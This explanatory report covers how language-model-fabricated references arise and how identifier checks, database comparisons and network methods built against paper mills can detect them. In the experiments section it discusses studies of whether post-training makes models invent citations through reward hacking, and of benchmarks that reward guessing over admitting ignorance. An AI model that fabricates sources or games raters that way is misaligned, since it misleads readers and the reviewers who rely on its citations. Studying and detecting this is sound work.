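# Detecting machine-fabricated references with methods built to catch paper mills

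## Paper mills, manipulated citations and references invented by language models

A fabricated reference is an entry in a paper's reference list for a work that does not exist. People wrote them, by accident or on purpose, before there were chatbots. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce many of them, and some get past editors and reviewers into print. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a sharp rise in fabricated references once researchers began using LLMs widely.

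Investigators of research fraud already had tools for detecting paper mills and citation manipulation. Paper mills are businesses that produce fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts and sell authorship on them. Citation manipulation means adding citations to raise someone's citation count rather than to support the text. Investigators use these tools to look up identifiers, compare references with databases, search for odd wording, and map who cites whom and who writes with whom. The same tools may not catch references made up by a language model, because those references are produced in a different way.

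### What a reference contains and who keeps the records

LLRX's *When scientific citations go rogue* (2024) explains that a reference gives at least a title, the authors' names, a year and a venue (the journal or conference). Many references also include an identifier, a registered code for the work. The most common is the DOI (digital object identifier), which publishers register through an agency. Preprints on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, have arXiv numbers, and biomedical articles have PubMed IDs. An identifier resolves if looking it up leads to a registered record.

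Nobody keeps a complete list of scholarly publications. Crossref (2026), the agency most journal publishers use to register DOIs, counted 182.5 million records in April. OpenAlex (2026), a free index that draws on Crossref and many other sources, reported 477 million works after adding 192 million from repositories and from DataCite, another DOI agency. PubMed, a service of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI, *PubMed Help*), covers the life sciences. The gap between the first two totals is a warning that many real works have no Crossref record.

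Publishers also deposit their papers' reference lists with Crossref. In May Crossref (2026) announced that it held more than 2 billion links from citing to cited works. Publishers had supplied the DOI for nearly half of them, and Crossref's software had matched the rest using other details the publishers gave. Some references stay unmatched because their details are too sparse or the cited work has no DOI, so the lack of a match is at most a reason to suspect that a reference is fabricated.

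Citation counts come from the same kind of matching. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay explains that an index collects papers, extracts their references, tries to match each one to a record, and adds up the links. A reference that matches no record usually isn't added to any citation count. Google Scholar is a partial exception because it creates stub entries for some works it has found only in other papers' reference lists.

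### What paper mills and citation sellers trade in

Paper mills mainly sell places in a list of authors. *Paper mills* (2020), from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, describes them as profit-oriented organisations that produce and sell fraudulent manuscripts resembling genuine research, and that may also handle submission. In *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven such businesses in seven countries. The median asking price for the first-author position on an article was 788 US dollars, compared with 420 for the fifth, and the most expensive position was listed at 5,631. The median is a first estimate, because sellers may accept less than they ask and Richardson and colleagues chose these sellers largely because their advertisements were public and easy to process. Some mills also sell other products,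 such as one apparently in India that offered textbook chapters, patents and design registrations.

Paper mills also sell citations. Eggleton (2026), in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it*, reports that mills offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations, which they place in their own articles or have complicit editors and reviewers insert. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, tested whether such an offer was genuine. They had an LLM write 20 articles, put a fictional scientist's name on them, set up a Google Scholar profile for that scientist and bought 50 citations, which were delivered.

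Academics have a career motive to inflate their citation counts. When the same researchers surveyed faculty at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities, most respondents said they consider citation counts when evaluating candidates for jobs and promotion. COPE defines citation manipulation as behaviour intended to inflate citation counts for personal gain, including excessive self-citation and coordinated citing between journals.

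A purchased citation is useful to the buyer only if the index matches it to a paper on the buyer's own profile. The reference therefore has to describe an existing work accurately, although the reason for citing that work is dishonest. Even the fictional scientist's articles existed as documents.

A fabricated reference has no such customer. In Eggleton's view, it benefits only the author who took the shortcut. People falsely credited in one may well object. *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026), from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, describes a November 2025 paper in a pharmaceutical journal that credited one of the site's founders with a *Nature* article that does not exist. Tay points out that an index with loose matching rules can attach a garbled reference to a similar real paper. This occasionally raises a real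 person's citation count, but only by accident, so no seller could guarantee it.

### How a language model writes a reference to nothing

An LLM learns from a large body of text how likely each word is to come next, given the words before it, and it writes by producing a likely continuation. References follow regular patterns. Surnames come with initials, titles use the vocabulary of the field, and the journal publishes papers with similar titles. A model can produce a reference that fits these patterns but matches no real publication, because nothing in the process requires a lookup.

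In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to the way developers train the models. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, and neither does much of what distinguishes one obscure paper from another. For facts without a pattern, they derive a lower limit on the error rate. Right after a model is trained on text, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

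This limit comes from comparing how often a model writes falsehoods with how often it makes mistakes when its own probabilities are used to sort true statements from false ones, in a set that is half true statements and half random falsehoods. Where possible falsehoods far outnumber truths, the first rate is at least roughly twice the second. This is surely the case for references, since there are countless plausible combinations of author, title and year for each real one. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher.

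*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) reports a finding consistent with this account: the more often a work had been cited, the more accurately the model described it. Beyond about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. The risk of error is greatest with little-known papers, which reviewers are also least able to check from memory.

Connecting the model to a search tool helps, but how much depends on the design. Tay describes academic tools in which the software fetches documents from a curated database and the model writes only a document's identifying code. An ordinary program then fills in the authors and title from the stored record, so the model cannot invent them. Open web search is less safe. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a non-existent paper, it answered that the paper was real, based on a web page that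 had cited it.

### Kinds of faulty reference

Some references are entirely invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gives the example of an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The reference includes a real journal, a volume, page numbers and a DOI, but the article does not exist.

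Chimeric references, which are fabricated from parts of real publications, are harder to spot. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026), who coined the term, describes a reference to "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling", supposedly by Zhang, Chen and Zhao. A method called REPE exists, but a different team of six published it under another title, at another conference and with another DOI. A second reference has the correct arXiv number of a real paper, Self-Refine, but an invented list of authors and a title with the words "with GPT-4" added. İlter cautions that although a language model could well produce such fabrications, so could an author working from memory or a reference manager fed with bad data.

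Getting a detail wrong in a reference to a real work is a lesser fault than inventing a work, since a reader can still find the real one. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, lists wrong venues, wrong years, and identifiers that are invalid or belong to something else. Such errors can have mundane causes. İlter found a *Nature* feature by two journalists attributed to "Jo, A.", which looks like a garbled credit for its illustrator, Pawel Jońca.

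Researchers disagree about when errors in a reference make it a fabrication. One survey paper that İlter examined cites a well-known article on training language models but alters its title and the lead author's first name. İlter classifies this as altered metadata because the real article is identifiable. *CiteAudit* labels any reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated, which would seem to include this one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education research, excludes references that are merely incomplete and counts only those with verifiably fabricated details. Two studies can therefore report different fabrication rates for the same reference list without either having made a mistake.

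An accurate reference to a real work may still fail to support the sentence citing it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) treats this as a separate level in its ranking of fabrications and includes invented quotations and misattributed findings. Catching it requires a support check, which means consulting the cited work to see whether it says what the author cites it for. An existence check tests only whether the work exists. İlter wants tools to keep these two checks separate, and also to distinguish "not found" from "not checked". An existence check will not flag a reference to a paper mill's product, because the product exists.

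### The template reference

Non-existent references appeared in journals years before chatbots could invent them. Elsevier made up one well-documented example to show authors how to format their references: J. van der Geer, J. A. J. Hanraads and R. A. Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", *Journal of Science Communications*, volume 163, 2000. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, noticed it in an Elsevier journal's author guidelines and took it for the work of a former colleague with almost the same surname, but he could not find the paper. An Italian journal with a similar name existed, but it had started only in 2002, and 163 volumes seemed far too many in a field where journals usually publish one a year.

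Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, found 398 citations to the phantom reference in the Web of Science, a commercial citation index. Nearly 90% came from conference papers, and the phantom was often first or last in the reference lists that Harzing opened. This suggests that conference organisers gave authors a template with the specimen reference already in it, and some authors typed their own paper around the specimen and forgot to delete it. The inference is a good one because two of the papers also contained the template's specimen book and book chapter. Few authors had to make this mistake, since fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 papers in Elsevier's Procedia series of conference proceedings had the phantom.

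The template does not explain every citation of the phantom reference. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most-cited papers on the list, and eight of them cited it to support a statement unrelated to scientific writing. Harzing suspects that numbered references make such errors hard to see and that a software bug may have contributed. Two years later, in *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) put the total at over 500.

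Checking whether the phantom reference existed would have exposed it. Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* describes following its DOI to a "DOI not found" page. The reference was also worded almost identically each time, so one search found hundreds of papers citing it. Model output can vary more. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, they got three different dates. If invented references vary in the same way, a blacklist of known phantoms will miss most of the new ones.

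### What each method should find

The remaining methods look for traces of the business itself. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Blind dates* describes tortured phrases, which appear when software rewords text to get past plagiarism detectors, such as "colossal information" for "big data". It also describes a method that searches for odd research teams that have very young and very productive authors, have no senior colleagues, and form quickly and break up again. Dominy (2026), in *Authorship-for-Sale*, gives the example of an oncologist and an oceanographer writing together on astronomy. Bought citations also leave patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the ten papers that cited one scientist most all cited the same 45 works. They also found that citations jumped suddenly in suspicious profiles but rose gradually for comparable scientists.

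The last column below is a set of expectations, worked out from how mills and models operate.

| Family of methods | Trace it looks for | Should an invented reference leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier checks | A code that leads nowhere, or to a different work | Yes, if the code is invented too. No, if the reference has no code or carries the right one for the work it distorts |
| Comparison with bibliographic databases | No matching record, or a record with other authors | Yes, but a real work missing from the database can look the same |
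| Signals in wording | Tortured phrases and other marks of disguised copying | Probably not in the reference, which reads fluently. The text around it may carry other marks |
| Citation networks | The same works cited in bulk, sudden jumps in a count, fake papers citing one another | No, unless later papers copy the invention |
| Author networks | Co-authors with no shared field or history | Not among the authors of the citing paper, who may be ordinary colleagues. Possibly in the invented author list |

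## Experiments on the references that language models invent

To measure how often a language model invents references, researchers ask it for some and look each one up. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, put the share of fake citations at 55% for GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT ran on at the time. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gives 18% for the newer GPT-4 from the same experiment. Papers written in 2026 still quote both numbers, although few people use those models any more.

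### The same prompts three years later

Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to two recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that both rarely cite works that do not exist. Some other models still invent references. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a newsletter post published the day after their results, Turner (2026) interprets them as showing that the most capable models invent references at a rate at or near zero.

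The citation test was one of 50 in which Queen and Zou retested widely cited findings about LLMs, on subjects from flattery to arithmetic. They ran each test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of effect size against model release date. They call a finding expired once the line has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. By the end of September 2026, 22 of the 50 had expired, including the one about fabricated citations, and another 17 had weakened.

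The effect can count as "expired" while models still invent some references. If the original effect is simply the 55% rate, a fitted rate of 11% would be low enough, and an individual model's rate can be well above the fitted one. Two related findings have only weakened: models still make up the names of software packages and get facts wrong in niche subjects.

### Harder requests

A literature review is a relatively easy test, because the model chooses what to cite and can keep to famous works. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models for the full missing reference, including title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed ID or DOI. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had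 no web search. The team accepted any real paper, without checking whether it supported the passage. A program looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and the team reviewed the possible matches by hand.

Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper. This is close to Walters and Wilder's figure only by coincidence, because it averages over models with very different rates. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 10.2%. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Whenever a developer supplied models of several sizes, the smallest found the fewest real papers.

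Claude Opus 4.8's overall fabrication rate is low partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0% of the time, so it did better per reference supplied. Only one other model declined more than occasionally.

The 2026 models fabricate a third of the time in Topaz and colleagues' test and hardly ever in Queen and Zou's, probably mostly because the requests differed. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to fit one spot in a specialised text, where the suitable papers may be obscure, and Niimi had already found that models describe little-cited works least accurately. Their newest model also came out in May, while Queen and Zou's panel includes models released as late as September. Queen and Zou's literature reviews show how far the best models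 have come, but the biomedical passages are the better guide to what happens when an author asks a model without search to fill a gap in a technical paragraph. Topaz and colleagues caution, though, that their prompts demanded every bibliographic detail, which ordinary users may not do.

Lawyers and litigants have the same trouble with court cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton gave eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT the same 100 or so legal drafting prompts. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two case-law databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5. GPT-5.1 then did worse, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant deterioration.

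That is still a small fraction of the 2023 rate, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1. But the result shows that a new model isn't always safer than the last, at least for people who don't pay. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, so the number of fake citations in a document can rise even if the rate stays flat. Newer models also cite less familiar cases, which take longer to check.

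### How the request changes the answer

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) varied the citation instructions given to Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. They generated 36 academic-style documents and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, unsupported claims were the more common fault.

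Thirty-six documents, about nine per system, is a small sample. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) ran a much larger test in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, with 17,443 references from four models without web search. They put 144 questions to each model under several sets of instructions. The plain version asked for a paragraph with five references. A second version allowed only references from a fixed period, typically five years, ending in 2025. A third asked for a survey of the field with eight references. The last column below combines the date limit and the survey with an instruction not to claim access to training documents. That instruction made little difference on its own.

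| Model | Plain request | Date limit | Survey | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The percentages are the share of references that Zhao and colleagues could confirm as existing, through a close match in Crossref or Semantic Scholar. They are somewhat too low, because the program left between 36% and 61% of references undecided and some of those are real. When the researchers looked up 35 of the undecided references by hand, they found 16 fabrications, 4 real works and 15 that they couldn't settle either. The models are also old or small, so the percentages are out of date, though the pattern is more likely to last.

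The date limit did more damage than any other single instruction, though the references looked correct. Under it, at most 2.6% of references fell outside the permitted years and the format was right, but most of the cited works could not be found. Models without search have the least information about recent papers, which reviewers and editors like to see in a reference list. Claude Sonnet did better when asked for a survey, perhaps because a broad question gave it more room to use real works that were common in its training data.

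Naboulsi tested whether training causes models to invent references. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then post-train it with worked examples and ratings to behave as an assistant. Naboulsi put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) at different stages of this process. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi then changed only the prompt. Adding a request for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

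A sceptic might say that a request for citations simply produces a longer answer, with more room for error. Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for length and not for citations, and the request for citations had an effect 28.4 points larger. (Under the analysis registered before the experiment, which Naboulsi later corrected, the difference was 12.6 points.)

Post-training might do this through reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for the real goal. A rater who does not look references up will prefer an answer with many of them. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on the surface features of citations, and it rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that reward guessing. But Naboulsi is right not to conclude that reward hacking is the cause.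 The theory predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to invent was greatest, which did not happen, and obedience to the instruction could explain the rest.

For detection, why models invent references matters less than which writing habit makes them likely to do it. Asking a chatbot to add five recent references to a paragraph that is already written is about the worst kind of request these experiments tested.

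### Which details go wrong

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that models in earlier experiments got titles right most often and DOIs least often. In one of those experiments, Chelli and colleagues (2024) found that only 16% to 20% of DOIs in medical references were correct. Volume and page numbers were also often wrong. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of facts without a pattern, since a model can partly guess a title from the topic but not a DOI.

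Rao and Callison-Burch tested 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author, turned on web search, and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a format that many scientists use to store bibliographic details. The models only had to describe a given work, not think of one to cite. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field. Some errors were confined to one field. In other entries the authors, title and venue were all wrong, so the model had in effect described a different work.

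Topaz and colleagues found another weak point. They compared the details of 7,581 references in which the title was real and at least one identifier led to the right paper. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had made up the rest. Some models were far worse at this than others that found just as many real papers:

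| Model | Responses with a real title and a working identifier | Of these, author list correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

This doesn't contradict the older finding about DOIs, because a reference needed a working identifier to enter the comparison. Of all the responses with a real title, 28% had no identifier that led to the paper. In one example from Topaz and colleagues, a genuine study of fat tissue in cardiovascular disease came with the PubMed ID of an orthodontics paper.

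A detector can easily miss invented co-authors because the title and first author are correct and the identifier resolves to the right work. To find them, a program has to compare the whole list of names.

### Whether the same invention comes back

Harzing could count citations of Elsevier's template reference because they were almost identical. The biomedical experiment tested whether language models also produce near-identical references. In 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues removed a reference they had earlier identified as fabricated. If the surrounding text leads a model to invent a particular reference, the new references should have resembled the published fabrications.

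The new fabricated references rarely matched those already in print, so a blacklist of published fabrications would have caught almost none of them. The average similarity between the new title and the published one was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.90 the team required to consider two titles a possible match. Identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

This comparison is limited evidence because nobody knows which models wrote the published fabrications, or whether models wrote all of them. It also doesn't show whether two people who ask the same model the same question would get the same invented reference. Such repeats could still be common enough to be useful.

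Copying also produces repeats. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test by Fan and colleagues in which between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer turned up again later in the conversation, because the model works from everything already said. Tay worries that the stub entries in Google Scholar make an invented reference look legitimate to readers, and possibly to models that search the web. Such a model could then repeat the reference. A search for repeated references is therefore more likely to find invented references that people and software have copied from one another than ones that several models invented separately.

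### What web search changes

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, gives separate scores for whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The researchers started 950 conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asked two follow-up questions in each.

On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of content that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported content was about twice as common as reference errors without search, and about four times as common with it. The imbalance was greater for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, at 51.6% unsupported content and 6.4% reference errors. These two models are no longer the best available, so current rates are probably lower. The imbalance remains with search because a search result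 proves that a page exists, but the model still has to read the page correctly and report it faithfully.

Search also helps least with the newest papers, where models need it most. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower on papers from 2025 and 2026 than on highly cited papers, even though all three models could search. On artificial intelligence papers, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 59.7% for those from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended before either group appeared, so Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers properly.

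The Decoder reports a related result from a set of 350 short questions by Fan and colleagues. Models were much more likely to answer wrongly when the question was about something real but obscure, such as a rarely cited paper, than when it was about something entirely made up, where they tended to respond "I don't know". The researchers' explanation is that a few fragments in the training data are enough to trigger an answer but too few to make it correct.

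The most effective remedy in these experiments is to stop the model from writing the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool, clibib, that takes an identifier and fetches the stored record from a bibliographic service. When the models revised their first attempts against these records, the share of entries correct in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revising in a separate step introduced errors into 0.8% of what had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and fetched in a single step. Academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit go further and use ordinary code to write the reference. Tay checked 100 references from tools of this kind and found that they almost never invent one. The remaining faults were small errors copied from the index, and real papers cited for claims that do not appear in them.

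### What reaches an auditor

If every author used a current model with good search, existence checks would soon find few invented references. But not all do, and the published record lags behind the models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models with one another or with people. The median model was 474 days old when the publication appeared online. In 2026 the median was 531 days, and more than two-thirds of the publications tested a model at least a year old. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* that draws conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o. The journal had received it in December 2025.

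Those are the ages of models that researchers tested, and testing takes time. An author who only uses a chatbot to finish a reference list may do so the night before submission, which would shorten the lag. Peer review and production delay both kinds of paper, though, and a manuscript that one journal rejects may go to several more with its reference list unchanged. Papers from 2023 and 2024 also stay in the record, so an auditor whose sample includes those years will be reading the output of GPT-3.5.

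Newer papers will also contain invented references, and the experiments suggest where to look for them. They should be most frequent among references to recent or little-cited work in specialised fields, and in papers whose authors used small, free or offline models. Elsewhere, an auditor should expect fewer references to nonexistent works and proportionally more to real works with the wrong co-authors or another work's identifier. If HalluHard is any guide, accurate references to real papers that do not support the sentence citing them will be more common than either.

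## Checking identifiers

Looking up the identifier is the quickest way to check a reference, and it is a sensible place to start because language models get DOIs wrong more often than any other detail. A failed or successful look-up can prove different things depending on how the identifier works and who was supposed to register it.

### How a DOI works

A DOI has a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash. Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) describes the prefix as the number 10, a period, and a four- or five-digit number greater than 999. A registration agency assigns the prefix to a publisher or other organisation, which then chooses a suffix for each work. In 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012, the prefix belongs to the publisher Annual Reviews, and the suffix starts with an abbreviation for one of its journals.

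Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, reproduce a reference that a language model invented. No publication has the DOI it gives, but they point out that it begins like the journal's real DOIs. A model can learn this beginning because it appears in every DOI the journal registers. The rest of the suffix is unique to each paper, so the model has to guess it. A program that checks only the format will accept a DOI like this one, though it will catch cruder fakes, such as a code beginning with 7 that Crossref found.

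Twelve agencies register DOIs. To register one, the publisher sends its agency a record with the work's title, authors, publication date and web address. Anyone can then look up a DOI from any of the agencies through the DOI Foundation's resolver, which forwards the reader to the web address in the record or displays a "DOI Not Found" page if it can't find the DOI. A program can also request the record and compare the registered title and authors with those in the reference.

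A DOI's registration record is better evidence than the web page it leads to. A properly registered DOI can lead to an error page, a blank page or even a gambling site if the publisher has let the address go out of date. Crossref also describes the reverse problem, in which a publisher displays a string that looks like a DOI and links it straight to the article, so the link works when clicked even though the string fails when pasted into the resolver.

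### arXiv numbers and PubMed IDs

arXiv assigns its own numbers when authors submit their preprints. The first four digits give the year and month, so a number beginning with 2303 belongs to a paper from March 2023. A period and a serial number follow, and sometimes a "v" with the number of the version. Looking it up leads to the paper's page on arXiv. Authors can rename a paper between versions, and arXiv's look-up service for programs returns only the latest title. İlter therefore also compared each reference with the title of the first version, so that an outdated title would not look like a wrong one.

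A PubMed ID is a serial number, currently up to eight digits long, that identifies an article's record in PubMed. It does not encode the journal, author or date.

arXiv and PubMed number papers serially, so an invented arXiv number or PubMed ID will often belong to a real paper. That is probably how the study of fat tissue in Topaz and colleagues' experiment ended up with the ID of an orthodontics paper. DOI suffixes can be almost any string of characters, so an invented DOI should more often match no paper. But some publishers number their articles in sequence, and an invented DOI in their format can easily match a real article.

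### Identifiers that lead nowhere

Isaac (2023) explains in *Ticket of the month*, on Crossref's forum, that "DOI Not Found" means nobody has registered that DOI. An invented reference would be expected to produce this message, but the cited work may still exist. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley, who works for Grounded AI, a company that sells a citation checker, gives the example of a dental paper that cited a genuine clinical trial on tooth bleaching with an invalid DOI. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o produced 176 references for literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20% were fabricated, and 45% of the references to real publications contained errors, often in the DOI. An unregistered DOI may therefore be a sign that an author used a language model, even if the cited work is real.

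In other cases the citing author copied the DOI correctly, but the publisher had not registered it. Some journals use software that automatically assigns a DOI to every article but doesn't necessarily send it to Crossref, and others have fallen behind with their fees. In 2025 an author complained on the same forum that the DOIs for a whole issue of the *Sokoto Journal of Veterinary Sciences* did not work. Crossref's staff found that the DOIs in the two latest issues were unregistered, and the organisation responsible then registered them. Until then, correct references to real papers in those issues would have had DOIs that did not work.

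Some codes will never resolve. İlter found two references with codes beginning 10.5555, which the computing society ACM displays as DOIs on its website but has not registered. Crossref also encounters journals with codes from organizations that imitate the DOI system, often through websites with nearly the same address as the real one. It requires these journals to remove the codes before joining, but until they do, an author who accurately cites one of their articles will give an identifier that does not resolve.

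Copying adds more errors. People confuse the letter O with zero and the letter l with one, include the full stop at the end of a reference, or paste a special character from a PDF where the DOI has a hyphen. Software that reads reference lists also makes mistakes.

The resolver itself can fail. According to the DOI Foundation (2026), four servers that look up Crossref's DOIs became unstable on 17 March 2026 after a surge in traffic, and most look-ups failed for about three hours. A program that treated failed look-ups as missing papers would have reported many real papers as missing that morning, while İlter's program would have recorded them as "not checked".

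An identifier that still doesn't resolve after obvious errors are corrected is a reason to search for the title. It becomes serious evidence of fabrication if the title can't be found either, particularly if the reference names a volume and page of an accessible journal where a different article appears.

### What Crossref's figures show about invented DOIs

Crossref knows that language models produce bad DOIs, but its figures don't show how many. *Resolution report*, a Crossref help page last updated in August 2025, explains the statistics that Crossref sends to publishers every month, including a list of DOIs with the publisher's prefix that somebody tried and failed to look up. Crossref lists automated traffic, "including errors made by large language models", among the possible causes of a rise in look-ups. It considers a failure rate of 2% to 3% normal.

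That percentage is a share of attempts to look up a DOI. A dead DOI that a thousand people click on counts a thousand times, and an invented DOI that nobody clicks on isn't counted. So the figure doesn't show that 2% to 3% of the DOIs in reference lists are wrong, let alone invented.

The failure rate can also jump for reasons unrelated to invention. In *Failed resolutions with landing page URL instead of DOIs*, a small publisher reports 50 failures in 237 attempts in February 2026, up from 3 in 136 the month before. Forty-eight of the 50 failed attempts looked up a string containing the address of the publisher's own website in place of the DOI. The other two were for a title the publisher had forgotten to register.

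Crossref also collects evidence from readers who reach its "DOI Not Found" page. They can fill in a form there, and Crossref forwards the complaint to the publisher with the DOI's prefix. Crossref's *DOI error report* estimates that about two-thirds of these complaints concern "real" problems, and the first cause it lists is a DOI that the publisher has distributed but not registered. *DOI error report* dates from July 2024, so invented DOIs may have changed the proportions since.

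Crossref's November 2025 post on fake DOIs is mainly about the imitation codes that journals display, and gives no figures for chatbots. Still, the monthly lists of failed look-ups could help a publisher investigate invented references. The publisher would first have to remove typing errors and malformed addresses. It would then be worth looking for DOIs that appear repeatedly, have the right prefix and fit the journal's pattern but were never assigned, and tracing them to the papers that cite them.

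### Identifiers that lead to another work

If an identifier leads to the wrong paper, the reference contains the wrong identifier. An outage or an unregistered DOI can't explain the mismatch. Morley found a published reference to an article on thyroid nodules in *Cancer Cytopathology*, with authors, volume, pages and a DOI. The DOI belongs to a different article, and the one described does not appear to exist. The DOI's suffix is just an abbreviation of the journal's name and a five-digit number, so a guessed DOI in this format can easily match a real paper.

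But references to real works can also have wrong identifiers. In the 50 survey papers İlter examined, 30 references to real works had an identifier that led to a different work: 19 DOIs and 11 arXiv numbers. Five more had a DOI that didn't resolve. İlter found only 13 fabricated references in the same papers, and at least two of those had a correct identifier. An investigator who treated every wrong or dead identifier in these papers as proof of fabrication would have been mistaken at least three times out of four.

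Some of these errors have ordinary explanations. An author can copy the DOI from the next line of a reference list, or save the wrong record in a reference manager. A publisher may use the DOI of a whole book for its individual chapters, so an accurate reference to a chapter leads to a record with the book's title. Naddaf and Quill mention that a language model can also change DOIs when an author uses it to format a list of genuine references.

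The mismatch is still a good way of finding papers to look at. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist in Berlin, runs a program over references sampled from Crossref to find details that don't fit together. By April 2026 Wójcik had identified more than 500 papers with dead or mismatched DOIs, checked each by hand, and reported them on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research.

### Identifiers that lead to the right work

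A reference can contain false details even when its identifier leads to the work it seems to describe. One of İlter's chimeric references has the correct arXiv number of CodeMixBench, a preprint by Sheokand and Sawant, but it also has two extra authors, an altered title and the name of a conference. A program that only tests whether the number resolves will pass this reference, like the one to Self-Refine, and a reader who clicks on the number will see a real paper on the expected subject.

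The program can catch such a reference only by comparing it with the whole record, which is also how it finds the made-up co-authors in Topaz and colleagues' experiment. Morley gives a published example that has the title, journal, volume and pages of a real paper on fat cells but names three other people as its authors. Those three had published together, but on gene expression in the brain.

Even after a full comparison, the checker must decide whether a mismatched reference is a fabrication or a real work with altered details. İlter also found a reference with the correct arXiv number of a paper on faults in power grids, but with a different title and different initials for the authors. İlter counts this as a real work with altered details, and the Self-Refine reference as a fabrication. Because the number is correct in both cases, the distinction depends on how much of the rest of the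 reference still describes the paper.

### References without an identifier

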